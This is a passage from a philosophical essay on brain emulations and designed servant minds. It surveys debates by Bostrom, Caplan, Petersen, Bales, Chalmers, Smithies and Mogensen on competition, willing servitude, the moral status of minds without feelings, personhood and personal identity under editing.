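This is a good objection to the assumption that whatever hurts must also be inefficient, but how well it applies depends on how deletion works. Short-lived copies are deleted when their task ends, however well they do it, so dread gives them no reason to work harder and some reason to refuse the task. The objection applies better to workers who keep their jobs as long as they outperform their rivals.

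Even there, more fear doesn't always produce more work. Badly frightened people often concentrate poorly and hide their mistakes. A surgeon who thinks she would die for a slip of the hand, for example, may not report it. The most productive level of fear could still be higher than what most people live with, particularly in simple jobs where mistakes are easy to spot.

### Changing what pays

If competition threatens eudaemonic agents, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to stop other kinds of mind from arising. Checking each copy for errors would be easy, but minds also change as they learn, and modules can combine in unexpected ways. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure for more copies of themselves. To prevent every such change, a government might have to ban experimentation and stop society from changing.

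Bostrom prefers the other remedy, which is to make a eudaemonic life profitable. A ban on contracting out faculties would lose the benefits of the practice, so he suggests taxing it and subsidising minds that keep all their faculties. If the two groups in the earlier example were equal in size, a tax and subsidy that moved 1 percentage point of growth from those who never rest to the others would leave both growing at 9 per cent. Private donations probably wouldn't be enough. Even if a million people wanted playful minds to exist in the distant future, each would notice that her own donation made almost no difference and spend the money on something else.

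A single city could not solve the problem with such a tax, because a neighbouring city with no tax and no leisure would still grow at 10 per cent and gradually overtake it. The taxed city might abandon its policy if it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everybody enforced. It might interfere very little in daily life.

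The risks of global coordination could be severe. Bostrom warns that an oppressive singleton might rule the world permanently. Hanson also thinks that strong global coordination could limit copying, but says it would require extensive surveillance, which is difficult to manage. *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that all such efforts will fail. The case for accepting these risks rests heavily on Bostrom's doubts that property would be respected. If faster-growing cities left their neighbours' servers alone, a city that valued its Sunday afternoons could keep them even if it fell far behind.

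### Choosing workers who obey

Owners could avoid arguments about leisure by using workers who never asked for it. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson in 2016, predicted that a large majority of emulations would be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He argued that the law would not protect emulations because most people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human. Humans would choose docile brains to copy, much as farmers breed docile animals. To find out how well an emulation could work, an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then threaten every later copy with terrible pain for doing worse. Caplan regards this as an excellent outcome for humans because he doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious.

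Hanson thinks enslaving emulations would be possible but not very profitable, since free emulations would earn little more than they cost to run. One of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, points out that humans would also be far too slow to supervise them. If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, an owner who checks on them once a day leaves them alone for nearly three years of their own time. An owner could use other emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expects the overseers to sympathise with the workers.

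Caplan's threats also seem unnecessary if his workers are docile, since someone chosen for obedience shouldn't need to be tortured into obeying. Another reader, Matt Cederholm, suggests copying people who enjoy serving others, which would give owners what they want without the cruelty.

Some employers might prefer minds without feelings to minds with convenient ones. Mark Bahner, a third reader, argues that people would demand rights for emulations, perhaps including a minimum wage, so companies would build driverless cars instead of emulating talented drivers. A commenter on Hanson's blog says software is useful partly because nobody worries about hurting it. Laws that protected minds with feelings could therefore encourage companies to remove the feelings, unless the laws also restricted removing them.

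### Minds designed to want to serve

Instead of finding a willing servant to copy, a designer could build a mind that had never wanted anything but to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, argues that building such a mind can be permissible even if it is a person with the same moral importance as a human.

Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order out of flesh or metal. One button makes a child from a couple's DNA, much as fertility treatment does. Other buttons make people who dislike tobacco, love sculpture or delight in helping others. If evolution had produced humans with these tastes, parents would not wrong such children by having them. The machine could make an exact duplicate of such a human, and Petersen finds it hard to believe that the duplicate would be less free because somebody designed her. He argues that if a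 strong inborn love of sculpture leaves a person free, an equally strong love of clean, folded laundry should too.

Petersen's launderer loves doing laundry and gets what she wants by serving other people, so he denies that anyone is using her merely as a means. She would have to be able to reflect on that love and reject it, as Gandhi could refuse food when he was hungry. If she did reject it, nobody could rightly make her continue. If people stopped wearing clothes, we might have to dirty some so that she could keep doing laundry.

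Some would object that the launderer has a poor sort of life and that her designer should have given her better tastes. Petersen asks who has been wronged. If the designer had chosen to make a sculptor instead, the sculptor would have been somebody else, and the launderer would never have existed. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Petersen allows that it may be worse to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, but he sees nothing wrong with making both. He admits he sometimes still feels there is "something ethically fishy" about it.

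*What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues that it is unethical to create obedient servants with human-level intelligence. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether such servants govern themselves. To make the case as favourable to their designers as he can, he imagines servants who are happy, never do anything immoral, could leave at any time and had no earlier desires erased. But they have no desires unrelated to serving.

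Bales compares such a servant to the deferential wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and puts his wishes first in everything. The wife presumably still has some tastes of her own, but the servant wants to vacuum only because somebody else wants a clean floor. Bales thinks that a person whose aims all come from someone else's wishes lacks independence and self-respect.

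Bales credits part of this argument to Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who argued in 2020 that servants of this kind would lack self-respect. They were mainly concerned with servants who would give up their existence to satisfy a trivial human wish, and so fail to recognise that they mattered as much as the people they served. Bales extends the objection to servants who would never have to make such a sacrifice. Schwitzgebel and Garza also favoured designing AI systems that are open to new values.

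This argument is persuasive for a mind that wants whatever its owner wants, but Petersen's launderer loves laundry itself and might go on folding shirts after her employer told her to stop. To object to her case, Bales has to rely on how she got her desires. He thinks that designers show disrespect when they create somebody as a tool for their own purposes, and that a person's history can affect her freedom.

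In his example, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a student named Ann works hard by nature. Another student, Beth, doesn't until her dean hypnotises her into having a mind like Ann's. Most people would say that Beth is now less free than Ann. But the launderer's case differs from Beth's, because the dean overrode what Beth already cared about, while the launderer never cared about anything else. Mele's account applies to the launderer only if she is practically unable to give up her love of laundry, and Petersen stipulates that she can give it up.

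Bales has a better answer to the nonidentity problem. He gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room. This can be wrong even if it leaves her no worse off. He also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child to sell it into slavery. The child may be glad to exist, and would not have existed otherwise, but few people would excuse the parents. Petersen can reply that the enslaved child will want to be free and the launderer won't. Bales and Petersen would then disagree about whether it is bad to lack a freedom one doesn't want to use.

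Petersen's defence is most convincing if the launderer has other interests and could one day decide to do something else. He imagines her enjoying Shakespeare when she has had enough of washing. Bales's argument also allows for a mind that serves people as one part of a fuller life. But a laundry company would have little reason to build such a launderer if a competitor's launderers had no other interests and never quit.

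## Whether a mind without feelings matters morally

A laundry company could avoid making its workers miserable by building workers who never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. They might still be conscious, see the shirts in front of them and think about tomorrow's deliveries. If business was slow, the company might want to delete them. Whether this would wrong them depends on whether they have moral status, which means mattering in moral decisions for their own sake. A cup has no moral status, so smashing it may wrong its owner but can't wrong the cup.

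Philosophers often distinguish full moral status, which ordinary humans have, from partial status, which many people would give to a dog. A being with partial status matters for its own sake, but less than a human does or in a different way.

### Four views of what matters

Many philosophers think that only a being with feelings can matter morally. Jeremy Bentham asked about animals in 1789, "Can they suffer?", and Peter Singer argued in 1975 that a being has no interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. Smithies defends a version of this view.

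Chalmers thinks that moral status probably depends on consciousness but not on affect, such as pleasure and pain. He thinks a being that consciously saw, heard, thought and acted could matter morally even if it had no affect.

Luke Roelofs takes a position between these two: a being matters morally if it has conscious states that present it with reasons to act. Pain does this, and so might a conscious judgement that a vaccine is worth developing. On this view, a mind that watched the sky without wanting anything would not matter.

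Other philosophers think a being could matter with neither affect nor consciousness, for instance because it has plans and directs its own life.

Some people use "sentient" for any conscious being, and others only for one that can feel pleasure or pain. Two people who agree that all sentient beings matter may therefore disagree about whether an emulation who has lost her affect matters.

| Kind of mind | If status needs affect | If status needs only consciousness | If status needs conscious motivation | If directing one's own life is enough |
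|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical Vulcan: thinks and acts consciously, without affect | No status | Status | Probably status | Status |
| A mind that sees light and does nothing else | No status | Status | No status | No status on this ground |
| Philosophical zombie: acts much as humans do, without consciousness | No status | No status | No status | Status |

### Vulcans and zombies on the tracks

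Chalmers tests his view by imagining a runaway trolley heading for a conscious human. The driver can switch it to another track, where it will kill five zombies. Chalmers would switch, and he would be even more confident if there were only one zombie. If he is right, consciousness matters a great deal.

He is much less sure whether to sacrifice a planet of zombies to save one conscious chicken. In practice he would let the chicken die, because he might be wrong about zombies. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that zombies matter as much as chickens. On average, a thousand zombies then count for as much as one chicken, and a planet of 8 billion zombies counts for as much as 8 million chickens.

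Chalmers does not doubt that Vulcans matter morally. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one human, and "monstrous" to kill even one to save an hour of driving. He thinks killing a Vulcan is far worse than killing a chicken and about as bad as killing a human. If the driver had to choose between one Vulcan and one human, he allows that the human's prospect of a joyful life might be reason enough to save the human.

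Smithies doubts that these cases show Vulcans have moral status. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save time on the way to work, but neither has moral status. They matter because of what they mean to beings who do. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan's death would be almost as bad as a human's even if it affected nobody else, which few people would say about destroying a painting nobody would ever see.

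However, it is hard to imagine a Vulcan accurately. Mr Spock, the Star Trek character who inspired the name, has some feelings. Smithies also warns against imagining someone who has lost only bodily pleasure and pain. In an example he borrows from Fred Feldman, an injured motorcyclist has had so strong an anaesthetic that he can't feel his body, but he is still pleased to be alive, which a Vulcan wouldn't be.

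David DeGrazia describes a similar being in a way that invites the opposite judgement. He imagines angels who do what is right only because it is right and feel nothing whether they succeed or fail, and he thinks they have nothing at stake. Joshua Shepherd compares the two cases and finds both DeGrazia's judgement and Chalmers's somewhat compelling. When the description of a case can change people's judgements this much, those judgements are weak evidence.

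Some critics doubt that a Vulcan could exist, since even dull experiences may involve slight feelings of interest or effort. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that a scale running from unpleasant to pleasant should have a neutral point. This shows that a mind can be neutral at times, but not that it could always be neutral. If the critics are right, engineers who tried to remove all of an emulation's feelings would either leave some behind or end her consciousness.

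### From a little feeling to none

Chalmers also has an argument that relies less on imagining Vulcans. Its steps are:

1. Some possible humans have only extremely faint pleasures and pains.
2. These humans matter as much as anyone else.
3. A Vulcan differs from them only slightly, because it has no affect and they have almost none.
4. So slight a difference can't make a huge moral difference.
5. So a Vulcan matters about as much as a human.

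Rejecting the second step seems to imply that people with mild feelings matter less than people with strong ones. Chalmers finds this obviously false, and most people would agree. For example, a hospital should not make a placid patient wait longer than an excitable one with the same injury.

The fourth step is easier to challenge, because a small difference can matter a great deal when it crosses a threshold. An emulation with 1,000 backups can lose one at little risk. If her server fails and she has only one backup, losing it would end her existence.

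Chalmers's own view has a threshold of this kind. In a row of humans, each could have slightly dimmer experiences than the last, ending with a zombie, who has none. If small differences never affected moral status, the zombie would have the same status as its dimly conscious neighbour, and therefore the same as everyone else in the row. Chalmers could answer that having some experience differs in kind from having none. But Smithies could say the same about affect, because even someone with very faint feelings can be pleased about something, which a Vulcan can't.

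A defender of affect could also avoid a sudden jump. Let a be the range of somebody's feelings on a scale from 0 to 100, and let her moral importance be

m = a/(a + 0.1).

Somebody with the full range then has an importance of 0.999, and somebody with a tenth of it has 0.990. Importance falls to 0.5 when a is 0.1 and to zero for a Vulcan. The formula treats nearly all real people almost equally, but it still ranks them by how strongly they feel. There is also little reason to use it except that it gives the desired answers.

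The argument therefore doesn't show that Vulcans matter morally, but because of it, those who think affect is necessary have to explain why having none at all makes such a difference.

### Why zombies would not matter

Smithies offers an explanation that begins with zombies, which both he and Chalmers are inclined to exclude from moral concern. He asks what a zombie with friends and a successful career is missing.

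A mind without feelings might matter morally if things other than experiences can be good for someone. Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users a convincing illusion of a successful life, suggests that they can. For example, two wives might have exactly the same experiences even though one husband loves his wife and the other only pretends to. Most people think the wife who is loved has the better life. If real love can be good for someone apart from how it feels, it is unclear why friendships can't be good for a zombie, which has no experiences.

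Smithies proposes the following answer:

1. A being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it.
2. Things can be good or bad for it only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
3. Such attitudes give reasons only by disposing it to feel pleased or displeased.
4. Neither a zombie nor a Vulcan can feel pleased or displeased.
5. So neither has moral status.

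*Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, another version of the paper, says that zombies and Vulcans fail the same requirement in slightly different ways. A zombie isn't conscious at all, and a Vulcan isn't conscious in the right way.

The second step develops Peter Railton's idea, often called the resonance constraint, that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Without this constraint, something could count as good for her even if it would not appeal to her at all.

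Chalmers rejects the third step because he thinks judgements of value can give reasons too. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, also finds Smithies's case for this step unconvincing. Smithies says that judgements of value only pass on justification, but Mogensen points out that Smithies has elsewhere defended the principle that believing something is itself some evidence that it is true.

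But if judgements are enough to give a being interests, Chalmers has to explain why a zombie's judgements don't. He suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires can be good only for a conscious being. He admits that this is speculative, and Smithies objects that an explanation like this mostly restates what it should explain.

Smithies has the better explanation of why zombies wouldn't matter, but it implies that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive wouldn't wrong the Vulcan. Some people will be more confident that it would wrong the Vulcan than that zombies don't matter. They could reject his explanation and leave open whether zombies matter.

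### The Blob and the pure thinker

Smithies uses a simpler case to argue that consciousness alone is not enough. He imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts around the sea floor and can't move by itself. It has some sensations and thoughts, such as "That looks red to me", but it is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. Moving something red towards the Blob wouldn't benefit it. Smithies thinks people could damage or destroy it, as they could a machine, but not harm it.

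Andrew Lee describes a creature with even less in its mind. It is alone in its universe and experiences only a slight brightness. Lee thinks this experience has no value in itself, so the creature's world is no better than one in which it isn't conscious.

Chalmers is unsure whether a creature that experiences only brightness matters morally. He is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status, because any experience might put a being in contact with something meaningful. He also suggests that such a creature, if it were rational enough, would find its experience attractive. But if it could consider whether brightness was worth experiencing, its mind would contain more than the experience of brightness.

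Smithies asks whether consciousness without pleasure would be worth having. If an accident were going to leave him in a permanent coma, he says, he wouldn't care whether he spent it unconscious or hearing one monotonous tune. He accepts that other people might prefer the tune, but he thinks this would show only that they want to stay conscious, not that consciousness benefits a creature that doesn't care about it.

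He also uses Lee's argument about a creature that feels nothing but a mild pain. Suppose being conscious adds 5 points to the value of its life and the pain subtracts 1. Its life is then worth 4 points, so a lifetime of nothing but mild pain would be a good life. Someone who thinks consciousness is valuable could say it adds less than 1 point, but then Lee could imagine a milder pain.

Chalmers is more confident about minds that think. He imagines "pure thinkers", who have rich conscious thoughts about subjects like mathematics but no senses, no affect and no motivation to act. He says killing one would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human. He tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a mind partial moral status, and that conscious thought gives it full status.

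This proposal has awkward results. The Blob would have full status because it can think that something is red, while an animal that suffered terribly but had no conscious thoughts would have only partial status. If many animals think consciously, they would have full status too, and Chalmers accepts that he might then need further conditions. Perhaps the pure thinker seems important because its thoughts are rich, in which case one simple thought about redness may not matter much.

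### Motives without consciousness

A pure thinker with no motives wouldn't matter morally on Roelofs's view. But Chalmers acknowledges that a pure thinker may want to think about mathematics, and then it would have conscious motives. Only a thinker that had thoughts without any motive to think them would clearly be a counterexample to Roelofs's view.

Shepherd raises a more serious objection to Roelofs, who thinks it is a mistake to sympathise with zombies because they claim to feel things they don't. Shepherd imagines a Vulcan's zombie twin, which makes no false claims about feeling anything but has the same projects and values as the conscious Vulcan and asks for the same help. Shepherd can't find a good reason to sympathise with the Vulcan but not its twin.

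Shepherd thinks the best reply is that consciousness puts a being directly in touch with valuable things. But a zombie might also know that a sunset is beautiful, or that a sacrifice is noble, and act on that knowledge. He thinks reasonable people could still hold any of the main views, including that consciousness isn't necessary, and he doesn't conclude that zombies matter.

Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist who is about to cut open a small robot when the robot's mother begs him to stop. Neither robot is conscious, but Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, because robots like these have plans and ambitions. Uriah Kriegel objects that Kagan describes the mother with words such as "desperately" and "angry", which lead readers to imagine that she has feelings. The objection seems fair, since it is hard to imagine a mother pleading for her child without imagining that she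 is afraid.

Mogensen's argument uses a distinction between two parts of morality and doesn't depend on a scene like this. The distinction comes from Warren Quinn, the philosopher who imagined the man with the radios. One part concerns promoting other people's welfare, and the other concerns respecting their right to direct their own lives, even if they choose badly. A doctor who secretly treats a competent patient against her wishes may improve her health and still wrong her.

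Mogensen describes Artemis, an agent without affect. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is valuable, knows enough about her situation, and didn't get her values through manipulation. These features make her autonomous, and he argues that none of them requires affect. He also thinks nothing can be good or bad for a being without affect. Artemis would therefore have no welfare, but others would still have to respect her decisions.

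To support his claim about welfare, Mogensen adapts an example of Dale Dorsey's. Stan, a city lawyer, sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but he becomes glum whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him. The example is persuasive because Stan's feelings conflict with his belief. Artemis has no feelings to conflict with her beliefs, so it is less clear that she would be wrong about what is good for her.

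Mogensen leaves open whether an agent like Artemis would have to be conscious. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives an argument that consciousness may not be necessary for moral concern. Anything that can benefit deserves some moral concern, beings benefit when they get what they want, and a being might want things without being conscious. He doesn't quite accept this version, because he thinks welfare depends on attitudinal desires, which involve affect, rather than merely behavioural desires, which even a corporation might have. In his paper on desire, he therefore tries to show that some beings without consciousness could have welfare even on this stricter account.

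Delon argues in *Agential value* that things can be good or bad for a being that isn't sentient. Kammerer argues in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that consciousness probably has no special moral importance. Veit, however, argues in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that welfare requires consciousness, in response to a 2025 argument that AI agents could have welfare without it.

### Zero welfare or no welfare

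Richard Chappell, in *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), separates whether a Vulcan matters from whether anything in its life is good or bad for it. He thinks nothing is good or bad for a Vulcan while it remains one, so its welfare is "stuck at zero". But if somebody could give it the capacity for feelings, there would be a strong reason to do so for its own sake, because it could look forward to a better future as its own.

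In Chappell's view, a zombie, which has no conscious experience, has no welfare level at all, not even zero, just as someone without a bank account has no balance. On this view, making the zombie conscious would create a new subject rather than help an existing one.

Van der Deijl (2025) develops a similar position in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*. He imagines Constanze, who is conscious but has an illness that makes her experiences neither good nor bad for her overall. He argues that doctors who could easily cure her would wrong her if they didn't, even if she had been ill since birth. He concludes that she matters morally now, although her experiences have no value to her.

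One might answer that Constanze matters because she still has the capacity for good experiences. Van der Deijl tests this with a patient called El, who has to stay awake during an operation. Her surgeons could give her a drug that blocks all pleasant and unpleasant feeling, or they could remove the parts of her brain that produce such feelings and put them back unchanged afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way. If her moral status depended on having those parts, she would lose it during the second procedure but not the first, which he finds hard to believe.

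A being might instead count as having the capacity if somebody could give it good experiences later. That would protect El, but it would also give moral status to an unconscious program that engineers could one day make conscious. Van der Deijl therefore concludes that moral status depends on having a level of welfare, even if that level is zero, and that every conscious being has one.

Constanze's case is persuasive, but it may depend on her being the same person after the cure. If doctors restored her feelings, she would recognise her earlier life as her own. But if engineers gave Lee's brightness-only creature human feelings, memories and thoughts, it is doubtful that the original creature would be the one who benefited. Smithies could also question whether such a creature has zero welfare or, like a stone, no level of welfare at all. Van der Deijl would reply that the creature, unlike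 a stone, has experiences.

### What could harm an emulation without affect

Suppose an emulated woman who is developing a vaccine asks engineers to remove all her affect, so that nothing distracts her. She stays conscious, keeps her memories and still judges that the vaccine matters. Her employer can no longer make her miserable by giving her tedious work or leaving her alone.

He could still lie to her about her results. Chalmers thinks deception and unfulfilled desires can make people's lives go worse, however they feel, so he could say the lie harms her. Mogensen would deny that it harmed her but could still object that it interfered with her ability to run her own life. For Smithies, the lie might harm her future patients but couldn't harm her.

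They would also disagree about deleting her. Chalmers would consider deletion about as bad as killing a human. Chappell's argument gives her employer a reason not to delete her as long as engineers could restore her feelings, because deletion would take away her chance of a better life. That reason would no longer apply if the engineers had destroyed every record of how her feelings worked and could never rebuild them.

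Removing her affect could itself have harmed her. Suppose she would otherwise have lived another 40 years, with an average welfare of 6 points a year. If welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, she lost 240 points. If her average would have been −2, the edit spared her a total of −80. She wouldn't regret the loss of 240 points, but that doesn't show she lost nothing, just as a dead person's lack of regret doesn't show that death was harmless. If knowledge and success are also good for her, she lost less, because she could still have both. Chalmers says he wouldn't choose to become a Vulcan, because its experience would be so much poorer.

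If moral status depends on affect, the edit would also have ended her moral status. An employer could then persuade his workers to have the edit and delete them the next day without wronging the beings he deleted. Smithies could answer that the employer wronged the women they had been before the edit, by tricking them into giving up everything that was good for them. This answer is harder to defend if a woman understood the risk and agreed to it. Anyone considering such an edit should have a contract stating who may delete her afterwards, since a promise made to her before the edit could still bind her employer.

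She might also refuse to have her feelings back. Chappell thinks others would have a strong reason to restore them. But if she is as capable of reflection as Artemis, Mogensen's argument gives them a reason to respect her refusal. Her earlier wishes could help settle the matter. If she had asked for the edit to last only until the vaccine was ready, engineers could reasonably restore her feelings then. A Vulcan built from scratch would have no earlier wishes to consult.

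### Conscious thought before affect

The disagreement between Chalmers and Smithies has little effect on how people should treat animals. Chalmers thinks affect is among the most primitive kinds of consciousness, so nearly every conscious animal probably has it.

He thinks AI systems could be different. Engineers have standard ways to build something like perception and thought into them, but no standard proposal for building affect. Some people suggest that the reward in a learning program might amount to affect, but there is little agreement. He therefore thinks it seriously possible that AI systems will have conscious thoughts before they have pleasure or pain.

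If people believed that only beings with affect matter morally, they might build conscious systems without it to avoid harming anyone, and then treat those systems as tools. Chalmers warns that this could be a moral catastrophe. He agrees that suffering would be terrible, and leaving out affect would protect the systems from it, but that wouldn't make it acceptable to delete them whenever demand fell.

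## Whether the result is a person, and the same person

An emulation without affect could matter morally without being a person. A dog, for example, matters for its own sake but can't make agreements or be held responsible for breaking them. The emulation could also be a person, but a different one from the woman who asked to have her feelings removed, in which case that woman would not have survived the edit.

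Moravec predicted that nobody could call a mind human once it had replaced its simulated body and its inner mental processes. Even if he is right, the mind could still be a person, since an intelligent alien could be a person without being human. Being a person also differs from being the same person as before. If a man secretly took over his dead twin's job and marriage, the twin's colleagues would still be working with a person, but not the same one.

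### Whether she is still human

Many biologists define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) describes how the philosopher Nicholas Agar uses this definition to argue that radically enhanced people might no longer be human. Infertile people still count as human because they have human relatives and nearly the same genes as everyone else. An emulation has human relatives too, but no living body or working genes. By this definition, she probably stopped being human when technicians copied her, so removing her appetites afterwards doesn't affect whether she is human.

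Moravec presumably meant something looser, that the mind would no longer think and feel much as humans do. Humanity in this sense comes in degrees. An emulation would be slightly less human if it lost hunger, and far less human if it lost all affect.

Blackford argues that neither reason nor morality requires anyone to remain human. But he wants people who change themselves to keep their empathy, because cooperation could break down between groups that no longer empathized with each other. An emulation's neighbours would have little reason to care if she had no appetite, but they should worry if she no longer minded when they got hurt.

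### Four accounts of a person

In 1694 John Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that has reason and can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, at different times and places. A woman who knows that she posted a letter yesterday meets this definition. Locke did not require a person to be human. He repeated a story about a parrot that could hold a conversation, and said that people who heard the bird would call it a very intelligent parrot, not a man.

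In 1785, Immanuel Kant divided the world into persons, who are rational, and things, which others may use merely as means. A rational being in his sense can set itself a goal, ask whether everyone could follow the principle it is acting on, and act on the answer.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that rationality isn't enough to make someone a person. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One wants not to act on it, and feels helpless when he does. The other has never cared which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called the second man a "wanton" and denied that he was a person, however cleverly he worked out how to get the drug.

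In 1976, Daniel Dennett listed six conditions for being a person. A person is rational, has beliefs and other mental states, uses language, and is conscious of itself in some special way. Others treat it as a person, and it can treat them as persons in return. Dennett thought that nobody meets these conditions perfectly and that any threshold for personhood would be arbitrary.

The condition about how others treat a person is more plausible if it requires only that others could sensibly treat her as a person. Slaves were persons even though their owners treated them as property. If the condition required actual treatment, the owner of an emulation's server could make her a non-person simply by treating her as equipment.

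### Five minds

Suppose engineers make a faithful emulation of an architect and then edit the emulation in four stages. First they remove her bodily drives, such as hunger, sexual desire and physical pain. Then they remove all affect. Next they remove her own goals, so that she will design anything a client asks for but has no preference about what she designs or whether she designs at all. Finally they remove her consciousness, leaving software that produces the same drawings.

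The table shows whether she would still be a person on each account, assuming an emulation can be conscious. Anil Seth doubts that it can.

| Account | Faithful emulation | No bodily drives | No affect | No goals of her own | No consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke: knows itself over time | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| Kant: rational agency | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
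| Frankfurt: cares which desires move it | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Dennett: six conditions | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |

No account on this list makes appetite a condition of being a person. Frankfurt's comes closest, since cravings are typical of the desires people wish they could resist. But without cravings, the architect could still envy a rival and want the envy not to affect her work.

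**No affect.** Locke's definition doesn't mention feelings, but later in the same chapter, with reward and punishment in mind, he calls "person" a legal term that applies only to intelligent agents who can follow a law and be happy or miserable. Prison would not make an architect without affect miserable, but if one of her roofs collapsed, she could still admit the mistake, pay for the repairs and accept a ban on designing roofs. That covers most of what people want when they hold someone responsible, so she should probably count as a person.

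Kant said in a lecture that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would be moved by nothing, which seems to rule out the architect as an agent. Yet he also held that a perfectly good will would act rightly without needing any feeling, so he can't have thought that all rational action depends on feeling. The architect doesn't have a perfectly good will, so she remains an agent only if her judgement that a school needs more daylight can move her to add windows, as Chalmers thinks it can.

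Whether she passes Frankfurt's test depends on the same dispute. If judgements like hers can amount to desires, she can pass by judging that her habit of reusing old designs shouldn't guide her and trying to stop. If Smithies is right that every desire involves a disposition to feel pleased or displeased, she has no desires to choose between and fails the test.

An architect with no goals of her own still knows that she drew yesterday's plans, so she meets Locke's definition of a person. But it would be odd to hold her responsible for the plans, because if she had designed a torture chamber, people would blame the client.

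She fails Kant's test because her clients set all her goals, and she fails Frankfurt's because she doesn't care which request she acts on. But a mind designed to want to serve has at least one goal of its own, and it may be able to ask whether that goal is good.

Dennett's conditions are harder to apply. He ascribed beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they help to predict, so he could say the architect wants to finish whatever the last client asked for. She also uses language. But she would help one client ruin another as readily as design a library, so it is doubtful that she can treat other people as persons.

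**No consciousness.** Locke would not count the unconscious software as a person because he thought consciousness makes a thinking being a self. Dennett denied that a mind could keep all its abilities and lose only consciousness. He would say the engineers had either removed some abilities as well or failed to remove consciousness. He would therefore judge the software much as he would judge the architect without goals.

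If the engineers restored the software's goals and its concern about which goals it acts on, Kant's and Frankfurt's tests, as stated here, would give no clear reason to exclude it. Anyone who finds calling this software a person absurd would have to add a requirement of consciousness to those tests.

On three of the four accounts of personhood, an emulation puts her status as a person at greater risk by giving up her own goals than by giving up her feelings. A newborn baby fails all four tests and is not disposable, so failing them would not make an emulation disposable either.

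### Copying a pattern and changing it

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) describes a gradual replacement much like the one Karnofsky imagined. A robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with software, about 100 neurons at a time, while the patient stays conscious and never loses her train of thought.

Some people would say the patient gradually dies and a copy takes her place. Moravec calls their view "body identity", the idea that a person is the particular stuff in her body. He prefers "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in her head and body, whatever carries it out.

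He compares a person to a message. "I am not jelly" is one message however many copies a printer makes, and it survives until the last copy is gone and everyone has forgotten it. Changing "jelly" to "peanut butter" makes it a different message.

If a woman is a pattern, a faithful copy preserves her, but removing her affect changes the pattern and may leave someone else. Someone who believes that identity depends on the body would think the scan killed the original woman, but would have no reason to think that later edits to the copy would replace it with someone new, as long as it stays on the same hardware.

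Moravec accepts that people change all the time. He thinks nobody would be lost if a machine made two copies of a woman and immediately destroyed one. But if both copies lived for a year and somebody then killed one, he would call it the murder of a unique human being. He can't say how long the copies have to live apart before they are two people, and he compares the question to asking when a fetus becomes a person.

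On his account, both copies are the original woman, so each should also be the other, yet after a year they are clearly two people with different memories. Derek Parfit avoided this problem by separating identity from what matters in survival.

### Removing one trait a year

Locke thought that consciousness of one's past makes someone the same person over time. He said that if a prince's soul moved into a cobbler's body and kept its memories of royal life, everyone would see that the result was the same person as the prince.

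Thomas Reid objected to Locke's view in 1785 with a story about a boy who is flogged for stealing apples, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers only taking the flag and has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

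Later philosophers answered Reid by linking memories in overlapping chains. They also counted other links, such as beliefs, intentions, desires and character traits. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called each direct link a psychological connection. He called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many connections as normally hold from one day to the next, and psychologically continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them.

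An emulation who removed one trait a year would show how connection and continuity come apart. Suppose she has 20 traits that all count equally, including her memories, tastes and loyalties. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that two stages are strongly connected if the later one keeps at least half the traits of the earlier one. After n years, the share of her original traits that remains is

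(20 − n)/20.

She has 95 per cent of her original 20 traits after one year, 50 per cent after ten and 40 per cent after twelve. By year 12 she is no longer strongly connected to the woman she was at the start. But in year 5 she has 15 of the original 20 traits, or 75 per cent, and in year 12 she has 8 of those 15, or 53 per cent. Both links are strong, so she is still continuous with the woman she was at the start.

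Something similar happens in an ordinary life, because a woman of 70 may have little in common with herself at seven. However, she has usually gained new interests and memories as she lost the old ones. The emulation gains nothing, so each edit removes a larger share of what is left. In year n that share is

1/(21 − n).

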